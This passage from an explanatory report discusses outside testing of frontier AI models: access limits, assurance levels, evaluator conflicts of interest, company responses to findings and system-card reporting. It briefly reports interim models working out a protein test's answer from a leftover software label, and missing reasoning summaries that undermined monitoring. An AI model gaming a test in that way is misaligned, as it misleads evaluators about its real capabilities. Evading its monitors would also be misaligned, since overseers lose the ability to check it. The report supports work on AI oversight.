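Some of the developers' reasons for limiting access are good. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model without refusal training. If an evaluator's notes on how it got past the filters leaked, attackers could use them. Access to word probabilities can reveal commercially valuable details, such as the model's size. Evaluators who work for several companies may also accidentally pass one company's secrets to another.

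Outside testing also takes staff time, and a month of it can delay a launch. If the developer keeps training the model during that month, the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluator tested. To address this, the developer can test the main version for 20 days and rerun the most important tests on the final version.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these problems. Evaluators can work through an online connection while the model stays on the developer's servers. They can use accounts that expire automatically, read sensitive documents in a supervised room and sign confidentiality agreements. One of the developer's employees can handle all their requests. These measures cost money, but banks and drug companies use similar ones when outsiders inspect them.

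The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, supports outside assessment more cautiously. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends it "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's claims, bring in different methods or supply missing expertise. This can help a developer use scarce specialists where they are most needed. But it also lets the developer decide when outside scrutiny is appropriate, and a developer with a weak result may be the least likely to decide that it is.

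Qualified evaluators are scarce, since only a few dozen organisations do this work. If each release needed five specialists for 20 business days, a team of five could test about 12 releases a year, provided it did nothing else. At four days each, it could test about 60. Developers and evaluators may therefore have to choose between testing a few models properly and testing many superficially. Proper testing seems better for the most capable models, because a superficial test can create false confidence.

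### Four levels of assurance

Even an evaluator with good access to a model may have to take the developer's word for important facts. SecureBio's main results for GPT-5.6 Sol are for a version that it was told was representative of the one OpenAI would launch. Without a way to check this, an evaluator can't be sure it tested the model people will use.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how far readers can rely on an outside check. It has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs):

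- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and can mainly draw conclusions about one particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, so they depend less on the company's statements. They also look at risks across the company, such as how it uses unreleased models and who makes its safety decisions.
- **AAL-3** reduces the auditors' assumptions further, but isn't yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
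- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. It isn't feasible yet either.

The access levels describe what an evaluator is given, and the assurance levels describe how much confidence its conclusion deserves. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could still learn nothing about another model that the company's staff were already using. In 2026, such an evaluation would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model that drove the Hugging Face break-in.

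Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions change. For example, an audit of a chatbot's filters would no longer count once the developer replaced them. This would address the common problem of developers citing old reports about products that have since changed.

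Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. They warn that audits could become "a checkbox exercise", which suggests they don't think more audits would be enough. They propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms that audit American public companies. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

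### Payment, access and personal ties

Many external evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even without a threat from the developer, an evaluator can see that it may get no time at all if it demands 20 days for testing, and that it may not be invited back if it publishes a harsh report.

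METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods. But it has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. It also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

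Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic, so they may notice things that a visitor with a week's access would miss. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and it could lose business if its evaluators upset Anthropic. The two companies did not mention this potential conflict in their press releases. Nobody has shown that either company influenced any findings, but readers of an Accenture report would need to know about the business relationship.

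Evaluators with no ties at all are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. A developer that excluded everyone who had worked in the industry or had friends there might be left with evaluators who couldn't recognise a bad test. Disclosure is a reasonable compromise for personal ties, but it works less well when the developer pays the evaluator, because readers still can't tell whether the payment changed the report.

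Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Illinois will need a way to do this by January 2028, when developers there must start hiring their own auditors.

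All large developers could pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to hire an evaluator for each model. A developer could then no longer reward a favourable report with another contract. But it might still refuse to provide its next model, or provide it for only four days. Kokotajlo argues that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, which would deal with the problem of access.

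### Whether companies act on outside findings

An outside evaluation may inform the public even if the developer ignores it, but it reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on such evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and classed 211 of them as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

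For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

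Companies may have acted on some of the 154 significant findings that make up the 86% without the study detecting it. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. It may also have good reason to keep quiet about a weakness that attackers could still use. If companies had quietly and adequately fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 57% of all significant findings. Evaluators also give developers some results in confidence before a release, and a study of published reports would miss the problems that developers fixed at that stage.

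The study also depends on the researchers' judgement about which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate. Casper co-wrote both the access and the assurance proposals, so he already supported stronger outside scrutiny. The counts may still be right, but a second team could check them by classifying a sample of the findings without seeing the first team's labels.

Still, the result is strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell what happened to a serious finding. Companies could fix much of this cheaply by listing each significant outside finding in the system card and stating whether they had fixed the problem, disputed it or accepted the risk. The evaluator could then test the fix, which UK AISI was unable to do for the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Casper and his colleagues point to industries such as food, drugs, energy, transport and finance as models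 for formal rules on response, verification and follow-up.

### Government access

Governments have some advantages over private evaluators. They can use secret information about weapons and attackers, and they don't depend on developers for income. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American institutes unusually detailed access to their safeguards, including several versions of their filters, descriptions of how the safeguards work and lists of known weaknesses. With this information, testers can focus on the most likely failures.

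However, developers control much of this access too. When UK AISI tested Astra, summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to use such summaries to monitor models during its cyber tests. It warned that missing summaries could also undermine monitoring that relies on them after release, if the problem persisted.

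In the United States, developers may offer up to 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409. The full 30 days would contain 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the same as the Code's minimum of 20 business days, but developers could offer a shorter period under the order.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the head of the National Security Agency both helps set the secret standard and applies it. The government could also answer this objection while keeping the standard secret. For example, experts from another agency who have security clearance could rerun part of the test and publish whether they agreed with the classification, without revealing any questions.

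### What a reader needs from a system card

Most people will never test a frontier model, so they have to rely on what the developer and its evaluators publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with question sets on chemistry and biology. The standard is meant to show readers what the tests measure, how developers run them and how the results inform decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with this standard. It argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements, which would be especially valuable when pre-release testing is rushed.

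OpenAI's system card for Astra gives two scores for one of its biology tests and explains the difference. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI treats a score of 80%, based on experts' answers, as a warning sign. Astra scored 63.3%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. Had OpenAI published only one score, its choice would have determined whether Astra appeared to be above or below the warning level.

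Such details, including how each tester treated refusals, also let readers compare a developer's results with an evaluator's. OpenAI tested Astra on SecureBio's 322 virology questions and reported 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong, or 63.1% with refusals counted as right. The gap implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions, so its score on the ones it answered was about 60%. SecureBio, which left refusals out, measured 57.8%, which is close enough for the two results to support each other.

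Another pair of figures is harder to reconcile. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol reported that, on a test of reproducing published AI tools for biology, the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. OpenAI's card for Astra lists 69% for Sol on this test and 83% for Astra "across the same six tasks". A different selection of tasks or a different version of Sol may explain the gap. Astra would seem 14 points better than its predecessor using OpenAI's figure for Sol, but only one point better using SecureBio's.

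A good report also discloses faults in its tests. OpenAI disclosed that some interim versions of its models had worked out part of the answer to a protein test from a label left in the software, and it is retiring that test. It also dates its changes to the card, including a correction on 22 September to health scores that a configuration mistake had distorted. These admissions may make the card look less impressive, but they let readers give the affected results less weight.

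Developers can't publish every question, because some contain dangerous information and publishing any question makes it more likely to end up in a future model's training data. Several developers therefore share more with chosen bodies, such as national AI institutes, than with the public. A public report can still say how many questions there were, who wrote them, how well experts scored and how many attempts the model had. If the developer has removed anything, it can also state whether the missing material would affect the conclusions, as SecureBio does.

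### When a reporting checklist helps

A checklist such as STREAM can help an honest developer that forgot to report how it treated refusals. It also shows what is missing. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, for example, five of eight companies did not describe their elicitation. A company can't easily claim that such information is too sensitive to publish when a competitor has already published it.

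Developers can also satisfy a checklist with very little information. In Astra's system card, OpenAI states that it tested "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". That sentence alone would satisfy an item asking whether the developer had described its elicitation, but a developer could write it after two months of work or after an afternoon.

This comparison gives a simple way to judge any item on a reporting list. If a developer with a poor test could truthfully give the same answer as one with a good test, readers learn very little from the item. "Did outside experts evaluate the model?" is a weak item because the answer is yes whether they had four days or 40. It is much better to ask, "How many business days did they have, which versions did they test, and what did they leave out for lack of time?" A developer can still give embarrassing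 answers and release the model anyway, but it would have to lie to make a rushed evaluation look thorough.
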